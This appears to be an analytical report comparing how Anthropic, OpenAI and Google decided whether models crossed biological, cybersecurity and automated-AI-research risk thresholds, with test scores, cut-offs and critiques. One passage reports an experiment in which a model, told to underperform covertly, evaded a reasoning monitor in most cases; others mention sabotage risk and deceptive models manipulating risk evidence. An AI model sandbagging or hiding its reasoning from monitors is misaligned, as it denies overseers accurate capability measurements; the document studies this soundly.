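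If either of the other readings is right, the trial could only show that a model's uplift was acceptable or leave the question open. Even perfect plans from the participants would have left it open, so the trial could at most have supported a precautionary designation.

### The other biological tests

The table sets out the main tests for the ASL-3 decision.

| Test | Cut-off | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
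|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial (uplift) | Acceptable up to 2.8; significant added risk from 5 | 2.53 | 1.70 |
| Long virology task 1 | Ruled out below 50%; ruled in above 80% | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task 2 | Ruled out below 50%; ruled in above 80% | 72% | 63.5% |
| Weapons knowledge questions | Expert level or better on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
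| LAB-Bench (four sets of questions) | Human level on all four | Three of four | Near human level |
| Evading DNA-order screening | Full success in at least one case | Not reached | Not reached |
| Expert red-teaming | None fixed | Substantially more risk at some steps | Some improvement, too little to raise harm |

In the long virology tasks, the model worked as an agent, using tools to complete a series of connected steps without a human participant. Anthropic developed the tasks with Deloitte and two specialist organisations, SecureBio and Signature Science. Scores between 50 and 80 percent were in a middle range that required more evaluation.

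Opus 4 scored 83 percent on the first task, above the rule-in line, so that test, taken alone, indicated that the model had the capability. Anthropic wrote only that the two scores increased its level of concern. Sonnet 4 scored in the middle zone on both tasks. Anthropic wrote that Sonnet 4 "remains below our rule-in threshold", which is true, but ruling the capability out would have required a score below 50 percent.

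One argument for discounting these scores is that they count the best of several attempts. The figure for the first task is the best of five, and a novice with five different answers might not know which one to trust. Anthropic made the same argument about a set of creative biology questions, on which Opus 4 averaged 0.45 but reached 0.81 when graders took the best of 30 answers. It considered the average more faithful there because an attacker could not check the answers. If the same is true of the virology tasks, both models were less useful to an attacker than their scores suggest. A cautious tester might still prefer the higher figures, since some attackers will be able to recognise a good answer.

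The 33 weapons knowledge questions gave the most reassuring result. Deloitte staff wrote them, and Anthropic compared the models' answers with those of novices, people with a relevant degree and experts with doctorates. Each model beat the experts on 17 questions, far below the 27 needed to reach the cut-off. But Anthropic considered the scores unreliable because people had graded the answers by hand. The test also did not distinguish the two models, and the older Sonnet 3.7 scored slightly higher, at 18.

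SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test covers practical laboratory problems, often with images. A model gets a question right only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect ones. Experts averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own fields. Sonnet 3.7 had already passed that level, so Anthropic called the test saturated. Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake, because the best score by any model at the time was 43.8 percent, which left plenty of room for improvement. Later results support them, with Anthropic reporting 42.9 percent for Claude Opus 4.1 and 47.7 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. Once models had passed the expert average, the test could no longer rule out dangerous capabilities, but it could still show how quickly models were improving.

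On LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about laboratory research, Opus 4 matched or beat humans in three of the four categories. It scored well below them in the fourth, interpreting figures, which was the only reason it stayed under the cut-off. The models had no search or bioinformatics tools during the test, so their scores may have understated what they could do.

No model completed the test of evading DNA suppliers' order screening, although all of them passed some parts. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* later corrected an error in how the company had presented two of the test's criteria.

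The last source of evidence was expert opinion. Deloitte's biosecurity staff spent three days questioning the models and reported whether releasing each one without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully raise the risk. They saw a substantial increase for Opus 4 at some steps toward a weapon, but only modest changes for Sonnet 4. Both models made errors that would have stopped many attackers. This evidence probably mattered a good deal, since several outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested. It is also the hardest evidence for outsiders to assess, because Anthropic did not publish the experts' reports.

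### Why Anthropic designated only Opus 4

The decision began with Anthropic's assessment of Sonnet 3.7. The company had ruled out CBRN-3 capabilities for that model even though the model scored 69.7 percent on an earlier version of the virology tasks, in the middle zone. It did so partly because no participant in the planning trials had produced a convincing plan without critical failures. But it also warned of "a substantial probability" that its next model would need ASL-3 safeguards.

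After releasing Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic decided to put stronger protections on its next frontier model for practice, even if it had not yet found them necessary. It had therefore chosen its default for Opus 4 before it had the final test results. Only clear evidence that the model was safe, or that it needed even stronger safeguards, could have changed that choice.

The Opus 4 decision was a weaker test of the if-then rule than it may seem, because the company had already prepared the safeguards and had its own reasons to use them. A harder test would be a model for which the company expected to rule out dangerous capabilities but could not, with no safeguards ready and a release date approaching.

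The standard of evidence also seems to have changed between the two models. Every participant in the Opus 4 trial made critical failures too, but this was no longer enough to clear the model. Anthropic had good reason to give it less weight. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that participants with the Claude 4 models made substantially fewer critical failures than the control group. If the number keeps falling, a test that checks only whether each plan has at least one such failure will give the same result until some plans have none.

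Anthropic argued that Sonnet 4 had not improved enough over Sonnet 3.7 to need ASL-3. There is fairly strong evidence that Sonnet 4 was less dangerous than Opus 4, which did better in the planning trial and on both virology tasks, and worried the red-teamers more. But the policy required Anthropic to show that Sonnet 4 was unlikely to reach the threshold, and the comparison with Opus 4 does not show that. If the threshold was only slightly above Sonnet 3.7, both newer models could have been over it.

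A comparison with an already cleared model is also only as reliable as the evidence that cleared that model, and Sonnet 3.7 had scored in the middle zone on the virology tasks. A developer who repeated this argument for each new model could approach a threshold in steps that are each too small to matter. Anthropic warned in its discussion of the creative biology questions that gradual changes can hide the crossing of an important threshold.

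The case for clearing Sonnet 4 is therefore reasonable but incomplete. It rests mainly on the red-teamers' opinion and a planning trial with an older snapshot, while two virology scores warranted more evaluation. In the previous section's illustration, a 2.5 percent chance of being over the threshold was enough to justify safeguards. A 5 percent chance of exceeding 2.8 in a written trial may be too large to ignore, although it is not equivalent to a 5 percent chance of being over CBRN-3.

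Anthropic also had to show that Opus 4 did not need the ASL-4 Standard, and the evidence for this was more one-sided. Both models scored clearly below the rule-out line on four of six computational biology tasks. They did better on the other two, but some of the answers were available in published papers or in the models' training data, so high scores did not always reflect the skills Anthropic wanted to measure. Opus 4 averaged 0.45 ± 0.08 on the creative biology questions, close to Sonnet 3.7's 0.41 ± 0.1. After two days of testing, one outside expert thought Opus 4 was unlikely to give other experts a worrying amount of help.

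A later result fits that judgment. In a trial where PhD biologists planned a demanding virology protocol, Anthropic set its threshold at an uplift of more than 2, which participants could reach. Opus 4 gave an uplift of 1.82, and Claude Opus 4.5 gave 1.97. Opus 4 was below the ASL-4 threshold, but not by as much as Anthropic's May 2025 phrase "substantially below" might suggest.

### Epoch AI's critique and the replies to it

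Ho and Berg examined the biological tests used by eight AI developers and concluded that these tests do not provide strong evidence that AI models can help amateurs make biological weapons. Their three main complaints all apply to the Opus 4 decision.

The first was about question-and-answer benchmarks, which made up about 40 percent of Anthropic's biological tests and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's. Models quickly surpass human performance on them, but nobody knows what that means for real attacks, because laboratory work is far messier than answering questions. Ho and Berg gave the Virology Capabilities Test more weight than the others because its questions are hard and cover practical know-how that is difficult to find online, but they were still reluctant to infer real uplift from it.

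They also objected that outsiders know very little about the remaining tests. Anthropic did not publish the planning trial's rubric or explain where its lines came from. Some secrecy is sensible, because a detailed rubric for a weapons plan would help an attacker. But Ho and Berg argued that this cannot explain why Anthropic left out harmless details such as the range of possible scores. Anthropic also left out the meaning of the ±, which is similarly harmless. They suggested that tests by third parties might deserve more trust, because companies have an incentive to test weakly or report too little.

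Anthropic can reply that it gave its complete assessment to its outside testing partners, and that the American and British institutes ran their own tests before the release. It also published more than its competitors, including the 5-times threshold, which people could criticise only because it was public. Ho and Berg counted ten biological evaluations for Opus 4, compared with four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and found that no other developer had given specific risk cut-offs for its tests.

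The third complaint was that the tests leave out what sceptics consider the main obstacles to making a biological weapon: tacit knowledge, especially the manual skill people acquire through laboratory work, and access to equipment and facilities. Scoring a written plan measures neither directly. If the sceptics are right about these obstacles, better plans might make little difference.

Ho and Berg were not convinced by the sceptics. They noted that virologists do not seem to regard manual skill as much more important than other obstacles, and that many people already have access to suitable laboratories. Anthropic described a 2024 experiment in which eight people carried out basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Claude made no visible difference, but everyone did surprisingly well, which suggested to Anthropic that tacit knowledge may be less of a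 barrier than many people think. The experiment is weak evidence for either side because it involved only eight people and easy procedures. Larger laboratory trials followed.

Despite their criticisms, Ho and Berg thought that Anthropic was largely justified in applying the ASL-3 safeguards. Their position is consistent because the burden was on showing that the model was safe, and tests that cannot show whether a model is dangerous are a poor basis for either announcing that it is or clearing it.

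The same reasoning makes the critique more damaging to Anthropic's decision to clear Sonnet 4, because weak tests are a reason for precaution. Anthropic said it planned to analyse and test Sonnet 4 further after the release, but did not expect the results to change its decision.

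## Making the same call at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI made its first precautionary designation on 17 July 2025, two months after Anthropic's, when it released ChatGPT agent and treated it as High capability in biology. It had warned in June that coming models would reach that level. Its reasoning model o3 was still below the threshold at the time, but OpenAI had already put early versions of the planned safeguards on it and used that experience to improve its filters and human review process.

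### ChatGPT agent

ChatGPT agent is in the same family as o3 but can also operate a web browser, carry out long research tasks and run code. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that the company did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which is its definition of High. OpenAI applied the safeguards anyway, on the recommendation of its Safety Advisory Group.

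OpenAI made the call because its earlier models were "already on the cusp" of High, and it believed that several recent improvements, each of which looked minor alone, could together push a model over the threshold. Small steps were therefore a reason for caution at OpenAI, although Anthropic had cleared Claude Sonnet 4 partly because it was only a small step up. But OpenAI's argument doesn't show which step matters, and OpenAI could have made the same argument about o3.

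Press coverage soon treated the precaution as a finding. Fortune (2025) reported that ChatGPT agent was the first product OpenAI had classified as High for biological risk, and said that "the model can provide meaningful assistance" to novices, although OpenAI had said it lacked definitive evidence that the model could do this.

### What OpenAI's own tests found

OpenAI ran four sets of biology questions. For two of them, it reported a "consensus" baseline, the score from using the experts' most common answer to each question.

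| Test | Human baselines | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on five stages of creating a threat | None given | ChatGPT agent and o3 above 20% at every stage |
| Virology troubleshooting (350 questions) | Average 40% | Every model above, including the older GPT-4o |
| Protocol troubleshooting (108 questions) | Median expert 42%; consensus 54% | ChatGPT agent highest, but every model below both |
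| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80th-percentile expert 63%; consensus 80% | Every model above 63%, none above 80% |

These results do little to distinguish ChatGPT agent from models that OpenAI had left below High. It did no better than its predecessors on the virology questions. On the tacit knowledge questions, the verdict depends on the baseline, because every model passed the 80th-percentile expert and none passed the consensus.

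Web access made the scores harder to interpret, because a model that finds an answer online may score well without being able to work the problem out. OpenAI tried to remove this contamination. In an earlier system card, o3 had scored 43 percent on protocol troubleshooting, one point above the median expert. After further decontamination, its score fell below the median expert's.

OpenAI also warned that its 95 percent confidence intervals may be too narrow. It calculates them by resampling the model's repeated attempts at each question, which shows how much the score would vary if the model took the same test again but does not fully capture how much it would vary with different questions. If a model always answers the same four of ten questions correctly, for example, every resample gives 40 percent and the interval has no width. But if the ten questions are a random sample from a larger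 pool, that result is compatible with a score on the whole pool of anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent. On a test of 108 questions, the error from sampling questions can reach about nine points in either direction, which is most of the twelve-point gap between the median expert and the consensus.

### What outside experts found

The outside evaluations gave OpenAI more reason for concern. Eight members of SecureBio tested a version of ChatGPT agent that had no safety training. It performed at about o3's level on tasks where searching helped little, but better on tasks that required finding and combining many sources. SecureBio thought this gave the model some qualitatively new abilities that would help an attacker.

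The clearest numerical difference came from ten very hard questions that required extensive literature searches. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs. A model with o3's success rate would get four or more right about one time in twenty. This suggests a real improvement, but the comparison favours almost any other model over o3 because SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong.

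ChatGPT agent did worse than o3 on two other question sets, apparently because the product changed during testing. It began answering after a single short reasoning step instead of carrying out long chains of searches. Those scores are weak evidence of what the model could do when it worked properly.

Seven other experts spent three to five hours each with the model and rated its success at 7.7 out of 10 on average. It came close to expert level at answering questions and giving advice, but was less reliable at carrying out tasks with tools. The experts thought it would particularly help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields who already had laboratory experience. Less experienced users would still need practical skill and judgment, and even semi-experienced people could lose months of work because of the model's mistakes.

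The High threshold concerns novices, so this evidence was partly about the wrong group. The experts did worry about a resourceful, persistent novice. OpenAI also decided to guard against the model helping experts make known threats, which its definition of High does not include.

### A novice trial with the safeguards on

OpenAI also ran a trial with contractors who had scientific or technical backgrounds outside biology. Each took two one-hour quizzes, one with search engines and other ordinary resources and one with ChatGPT agent available. On the first topic, the average score was 44.7% ± 4.3% without the model and 50.5% ± 7.9% with it. On the second, it was 37.8% ± 7.4% without the model and 36.9% ± 9.7% with it. OpenAI stated that the ± figures were 95 percent confidence intervals. Anthropic did not give this detail for its planning trial.

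OpenAI then tested whether the model had raised scores by more than 0.6 standard deviations. The results were not significant (p = 0.95 and p = 0.99), and OpenAI concluded there was no large effect. P-values this high support that conclusion, although a non-significant result is usually poor evidence that an effect is absent. A test of whether the effect was smaller than 0.6 standard deviations would have given p-values of about 0.05 and 0.01.

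The uplift, as a ratio like Anthropic's, was 1.13 on the first topic and 0.98 on the second, and the upper ends of both 95 percent ranges were about 1.35. Opus 4's ratio was 2.53, but the trials measured different things because Anthropic's participants used a model without safeguards, while OpenAI's used a pre-release version of the product. OpenAI's trial therefore suggests that the protected product gave novices little help, but it doesn't show how much help the underlying model could have given. OpenAI reported the trial as a test of the safeguards and did not use it to argue that the model was below High.

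### Why gpt-oss got a different verdict

Less than three weeks later, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b as open-weight models, which anyone can download. Filters and account bans do not work on such models, and users can train away their refusals. If OpenAI had treated gpt-oss as High, its only effective precaution would have been to withhold the weights.

OpenAI therefore tested how capable an attacker could make the model. Its researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in hacking, a method they called malicious fine-tuning. The resulting models did worse than o3. The Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either domain, even after this training.

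This test is more demanding than running benchmarks on the released version, but the comparison with o3 is a weak point. OpenAI had just described its previous models as on the cusp of High in biology. A model that scores below o3 is clearly safe only if it scores well below o3, or if o3 was well below the threshold. The conclusion also has to hold for longer than one about a hosted model, because OpenAI cannot withdraw the weights if someone later finds a better way to train them.

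OpenAI also argued that gpt-oss would add little to what was already available. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored at or near its level. One of the models compared came from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had made no designation of this kind. The argument is about how much harm a release would add, so it could be correct even if all the models were dangerous. If every developer relied on it, each could justify its own release by pointing to the others' releases.

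### Biology after ChatGPT agent: "treated as" or "reaches"?

In August 2025, OpenAI treated gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in the GPT-5 family, as High in biology and chemistry, and again said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. By July 2026, it was applying the label to whole model families. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it was treating all three models, including the cheapest, as High in both biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic, by contrast, had applied its precautionary designation to Opus 4 but not to the less capable Sonnet 4.

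OpenAI's wording became less consistent in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). In the risk assessment summary, OpenAI wrote that it had determined that the model "reaches" High in biology. In the detailed biology section, which gives the reasoning, it wrote that the model should be "precautionarily treated as High" and that laboratory studies of uplift might change this conclusion.

OpenAI based that precaution on four tests. Astra refused many of the questions, so OpenAI also calculated an upper bound by counting each refusal as a correct answer.

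| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Protocol troubleshooting | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Three of the four upper bounds are above their thresholds. OpenAI thinks the tacit knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench may be saturated and is considering retiring both. That would leave one test above its threshold and one below. The score below its threshold is too close to it to rule much out. With 108 questions, the margin of error around 45.4 percent is about nine points, which just includes the threshold of 54 percent.

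The result on the tacit knowledge test depends on how refusals are counted. The scores correspond to 38 correct answers out of 60, or 54 if the model's refusals, about 16 in total, count as correct. SecureBio leaves out refused questions in its own tests, which would give 38 out of 44, or 86 percent, also above the threshold. Testing a version of the model without safety training would have measured its knowledge more directly. OpenAI used such versions in its tests for Critical.

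SecureBio's results for Astra were mixed. The model set a record of 57.8 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test, but scored 61.6 percent on the World-Class Biology questions, compared with 67.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On agentic work, it reached 83 percent of published performance when reproducing biological AI models from scientific papers, while Sol reached 69 percent.

OpenAI ruled out Critical capability in biology because Astra did not reach the threshold on any of the four tests OpenAI now uses for that level. Three of the tests were new, and OpenAI called their thresholds preliminary and difficult to set. It based those thresholds partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

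Low scores are also weaker evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability if it can underperform on purpose without being caught. OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of Astra's cases, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it "would likely be unable to catch it reliably" if Astra tried to underperform covertly. The experiment shows that Astra can hide underperformance when told to, but does not suggest that it did so on the biology tests.

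In November 2026, OpenAI wrote in the assessment summary of its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol "meet" the High threshold in biology and chemistry. The published test results do not explain the firmer wording. Mowshowitz's commentary on the card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), notes that scores on the High-level biology tests fell slightly. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes and no distinct step up in biological capability. The system card's summary also states that GPT-6.2 Astra met the High threshold for AI self-improvement, the first model OpenAI had released to do so.

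### Cybersecurity, where a precaution became a finding

ChatGPT agent had performed about as well as o3 in cybersecurity, and OpenAI left it below High in that domain. Scores then rose quickly on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a prepared system to find hidden text. GPT-5 scored 27 percent in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 percent in November. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), OpenAI said in December that it was planning and evaluating "as though each new model could reach" High, which extended the precaution to models it had not yet finished.

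GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI again had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, but could not rule it out. A month later, the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) described GPT-5.4 Thinking as OpenAI's first general-purpose model to have "implemented mitigations for High capability" in cybersecurity. The phrase describes what OpenAI did, not whether it thought the model had crossed the threshold.

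On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in GPT-6 Astra. It based this on a few days of test results and expert assessments. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI wrote that it now believed the model met the Critical threshold.

Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the score was inflated, because Astra might have seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used another one it remembered. OpenAI then built a test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

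Experts also tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system. It found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. Opening a web page was enough for the browser attack to run commands on the host computer.

This is much more direct evidence than any of the biology tests provide, because testers can let a model attack real software on an isolated computer and see whether it succeeds. The difference helps explain why OpenAI could confirm its cybersecurity designation within weeks, while the biology designation in its detailed assessment of Astra was still precautionary more than a year after ChatGPT agent.

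The finding still required some judgment. One of the two ways a model can meet the Critical threshold is by developing such attacks without human help in "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI's published examples cover a browser, a browser component and an operating system, so the company had to decide that success on these would extend to many other systems.

### Google's early warnings

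Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each of its Critical Capability Levels to flag models that may be close to a dangerous capability. When a model passes the threshold, the company responds with measures such as more testing and earlier work on mitigations, and judges separately whether the model has reached the critical level.

In August 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of Gemini that reasons longer before it answers. Its model card reported that the model had reached the alert threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google judged that the model had enough technical knowledge in some scenarios to justify the warning, but did not conclude that it had reached the critical level. Gemini 2.5 Pro had already reached the alert threshold in cybersecurity.

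Google's alert is clearer than OpenAI's "treated as High" because it means that the model passed a warning line, but that whether it has the dangerous capability is still an open question. However, an alert commits Google to less. OpenAI applies its safeguards for High models to any model it treats as High, whereas Google can decide how strongly to respond to an alert.

Since Google added its tracked levels, readers also have to check which level a result refers to, as in the October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon.

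### How the decisions compare

| Model | Date | Domain | Main evidence | Wording | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Biology | Uplift of 2.53, close to a line at 2.8 | Could not rule out | ASL-3 Standard |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | Biology | Small gains over o3; concerns from outside experts | Treated as High | High safeguards |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | August 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Technical knowledge in some scenarios | Alert threshold reached | Mitigations and more testing |
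| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | Biology and cybersecurity | Below o3 after malicious fine-tuning | Did not reach High | Weights released |
| gpt-5-thinking | August 2025 | Biology | No definitive evidence | Treated as High | High safeguards |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | Cybersecurity | High could not be ruled out | Treated as High | High safeguards |
| GPT-6 Astra | August–September 2026 | Cybersecurity | Working attacks through unknown flaws | Could not rule out Critical, then "meets" | Delays, stronger safeguards, limited access |
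| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Biology | Three of four tests above thresholds | Both "reaches" and "treated as" High | High safeguards |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | November 2026 | Biology | Slightly lower scores on High-level tests | "Meet" High | High safeguards |

In the summer of 2025, all three companies had models that knew a great deal of biology, but none had shown that its model could help a novice build a weapon. Anthropic's policy required it to act anyway. OpenAI chose to, and Google issued a warning and decided for itself how to respond. The labels therefore do not rank the models by danger, and a model with a Google alert might be as capable as one that OpenAI treats as High.

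ChatGPT agent and o3 did similarly on most of the written tests, but OpenAI designated only ChatGPT agent, so the scores alone do not explain its decisions either. OpenAI could cite ChatGPT agent's advantage in research tasks, and by July it also had safeguards it had practised using. Anthropic, too, had prepared its safeguards before it designated Opus 4.

OpenAI cleared gpt-oss-120b, the only model in the table that a precautionary designation would have kept from release. The model's lower scores may fully justify that decision. But these cases cannot show whether OpenAI would make a precautionary designation if the evidence were as worrying as it was for ChatGPT agent and withholding the model were the only available safeguard.

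## Judging a threshold that is being redefined: automated AI research

OpenAI could confirm its cybersecurity designation within weeks because testers could watch the model break into real software. Anthropic had no such direct evidence for the threshold it struggled with most in 2026, which covers AI that speeds up AI development. The company considers this ability dangerous because it could bring on every other threat faster than developers can test for it. Anthropic rewrote the threshold's definition three times in the same year that it had to judge whether its models had reached it.

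### Why this threshold is harder to rule out than biology

In a biology trial, testers can give one group a model and another group only the internet. To run the same experiment on AI research, Anthropic would need a second company that was identical except that nobody in it used Claude. Without one, it has to estimate how fast its models would have improved without AI assistance, and separate AI's effect from the effects of extra staff and computing power.

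The evidence also comes late. Developers see how good a model is only after training it, so a faster rise in test scores reflects research from months earlier. Zinner reports that Anthropic warned in its share sale prospectus on 26 October 2026 that it might not identify a significant acceleration "until after it has occurred". A week later it added that this had already happened.

Tests of individual models are becoming less informative too. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) warns that AI systems may eventually do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment, so a deceptive system could manipulate the evidence.

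Anthropic has one advantage over biology testers, because AI research goes on in its offices every day and leaves detailed records, whereas nobody can ethically let volunteers build a weapon. But it is hard to work out what caused the pace of that research.

### Why the safeguards cost more

Anthropic can block a narrow range of biology requests without changing the rest of the model, but it cannot filter out help with AI research in the same way because its own staff use the model for that research.

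Anthropic recommends that any developer at this threshold make a strong argument for three claims. The first is that its models would not make users or thieves much more likely to cause a catastrophe, even those backed by a leading state. The second is that the models would not give employees with the highest level of access, up to the chief executive, the ability to cause one. The third is that the models are unlikely to cause one on their own. Anthropic thinks protection against states, which the ASL-3 Standard does not aim to provide, would require security at roughly level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND.

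Many of these controls would apply to the researchers whose speed is in question. Splitting up access to code, reviewing changes and monitoring staff all take time, so a developer that imposed them unnecessarily could fall behind its rivals. This raises C in the earlier cost formula, but H may well be larger too, because this threshold concerns all the other threats arriving at once.

### How the definition changed

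Anthropic added a threshold for AI research to its policy in October 2024 and split it into two levels in March 2025. A model reached the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. If a model reached this level, Anthropic had to write an affirmative case that identified the main risks from models pursuing goals their developers did not intend and explained how it had mitigated them. The main worry at this level was that AI systems would sabotage the company from inside.

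| Policy version | What meets the threshold | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1, March 2025 | Lower level: automating entry-level research. Higher level: dramatically faster scaling | Sets a separate, lower trigger |
| 3.0, February 2026 | A model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Harder, because the lower level is gone |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Models that could replace all research staff, or twice the progress expected without AI | Harder than one reading of 3.0, but with a second route |
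| 3.4, July 2026 | As in 3.1, but progress must also be twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI helped much | Harder |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) was part of a general rewrite prompted largely by competition. Under it, a model that could do all of a junior researcher's work no longer met the automated-research threshold unless it could also double the pace of progress. But the duty to report on sabotage became easier to trigger, because Anthropic moved it to a separate category for AI systems with enough access and autonomy to make serious sabotage plausible. The company promised to cover this category in its regular Risk Reports. It had just removed the junior-researcher threshold, but it also wrote that adding earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds might be sensible.

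Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) clarified that "two years of progress in one" means that AI capabilities improve twice as fast. Readers had noticed that the phrase could also mean that researchers become twice as productive, which is far less demanding.

The company illustrates why with a hypothetical normal year in which developers use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. Fitting two such years of progress into one would take an 81-fold gain. If computing power still only triples, algorithms must become 27 times as efficient, which is three years of algorithmic progress at the old rate.

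Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so faster researchers do not produce proportionally faster progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes that labour and computing power matter about equally, so algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. Tripling algorithmic progress then takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's range for this increase in labour is four to nine times, or about ten once she allows for the easiest ideas running out sooner. By the same arithmetic, doubling researchers' productivity would speed up algorithmic progress by a factor of 1.4 and overall progress by about 20 percent.

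Two other April changes made the threshold easier to meet. Anthropic added the replacement route, which applies if AI could do the work of all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the competitive cost. It also let a doubling count if the company only expected it. Anthropic said on its policy page that the update did not significantly change the substance, but wrote in the policy's changelog that it had made "some substantive changes" to this threshold.

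In July Anthropic added a second baseline. Suppose AI capabilities improved by at most 10 points a year before AI contributed much to research. Growth in other resources then slows enough that capabilities would improve by only 5 points a year without AI's help, but AI keeps the rate at 10. Under version 3.1, this part of the test is met because the pace is double what Anthropic would expect without AI. Under version 3.4, this part is not met because the pace is no faster than before.

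Anthropic reasoned that a steady pace of progress gives little reason to expect runaway progress. It wanted the threshold to capture the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems in an accelerating loop, and it conceded that this had proved difficult to define. The argument is reasonable for that purpose, but in the example AI supplies half of the company's progress and so has plenty of opportunity for sabotage. A judge would have to look for that risk elsewhere in the policy.

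The July version also replaced April's requirement that the trend "could lead" to even greater acceleration with a requirement that this seem likely.

### The threshold for novel weapons

Anthropic also revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026. The February wording covered models that could "significantly help" attackers, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, cause damage far beyond COVID-19's. The new wording covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. With such a model, a well-funded team could do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

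This change means a model must give more help to reach the threshold, but the damage it helps cause can be smaller, since harm on the scale of COVID-19 is now enough. Anthropic said it made the change to track more closely the threat it was concerned about. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic wrote in August that its models may give significant uplift to the relevant attackers but do not meet the new threshold. Some of those models might have met the old one, depending on how much damage they could help cause.

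### How Anthropic ruled the threshold out

In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, Anthropic noted that confidently ruling out AI R&D-4 was becoming harder. It promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. On 10 February 2026, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but admitted that this required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published the promised sabotage report the same day.

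In practice this was close to a precautionary designation, because the report served much of the same purpose as an affirmative case. A formal designation would also have required a follow-up assessment for the next set of safeguards.

The public could read only part of Anthropic's case. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in the company's February Risk Report, which covered Opus 4.6, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version afterwards. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on a version with five passages missing from the public one, as well as a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

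Anthropic also asked staff how much AI helped them, but people are often poor judges of this. In a LessWrong discussion started by wunan, critics noted that all the tests of AI research in one of Anthropic's system cards were close to saturation, and that heavy users reported a median uplift of 2x and a mean above 3x. They suspected that the reported uplift was inflated, and one cited an earlier METR study in which people overestimated how much AI helped them.

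A later figure of 4 times, for the Mythos model, drew similar doubts. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, the figure would mean AI help was worth as much to Anthropic as having every technical employee work four hours for each hour that passed. The post's author thought this very unlikely.

Test results rose quickly but covered only parts of AI research. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded at 76 percent of Anthropic's hardest and least specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In another test, each new model tries to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times the original speed in April 2026. Even with faster code, researchers still have to decide what to train and wait for the results,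 so neither test measures the overall rate of research progress.

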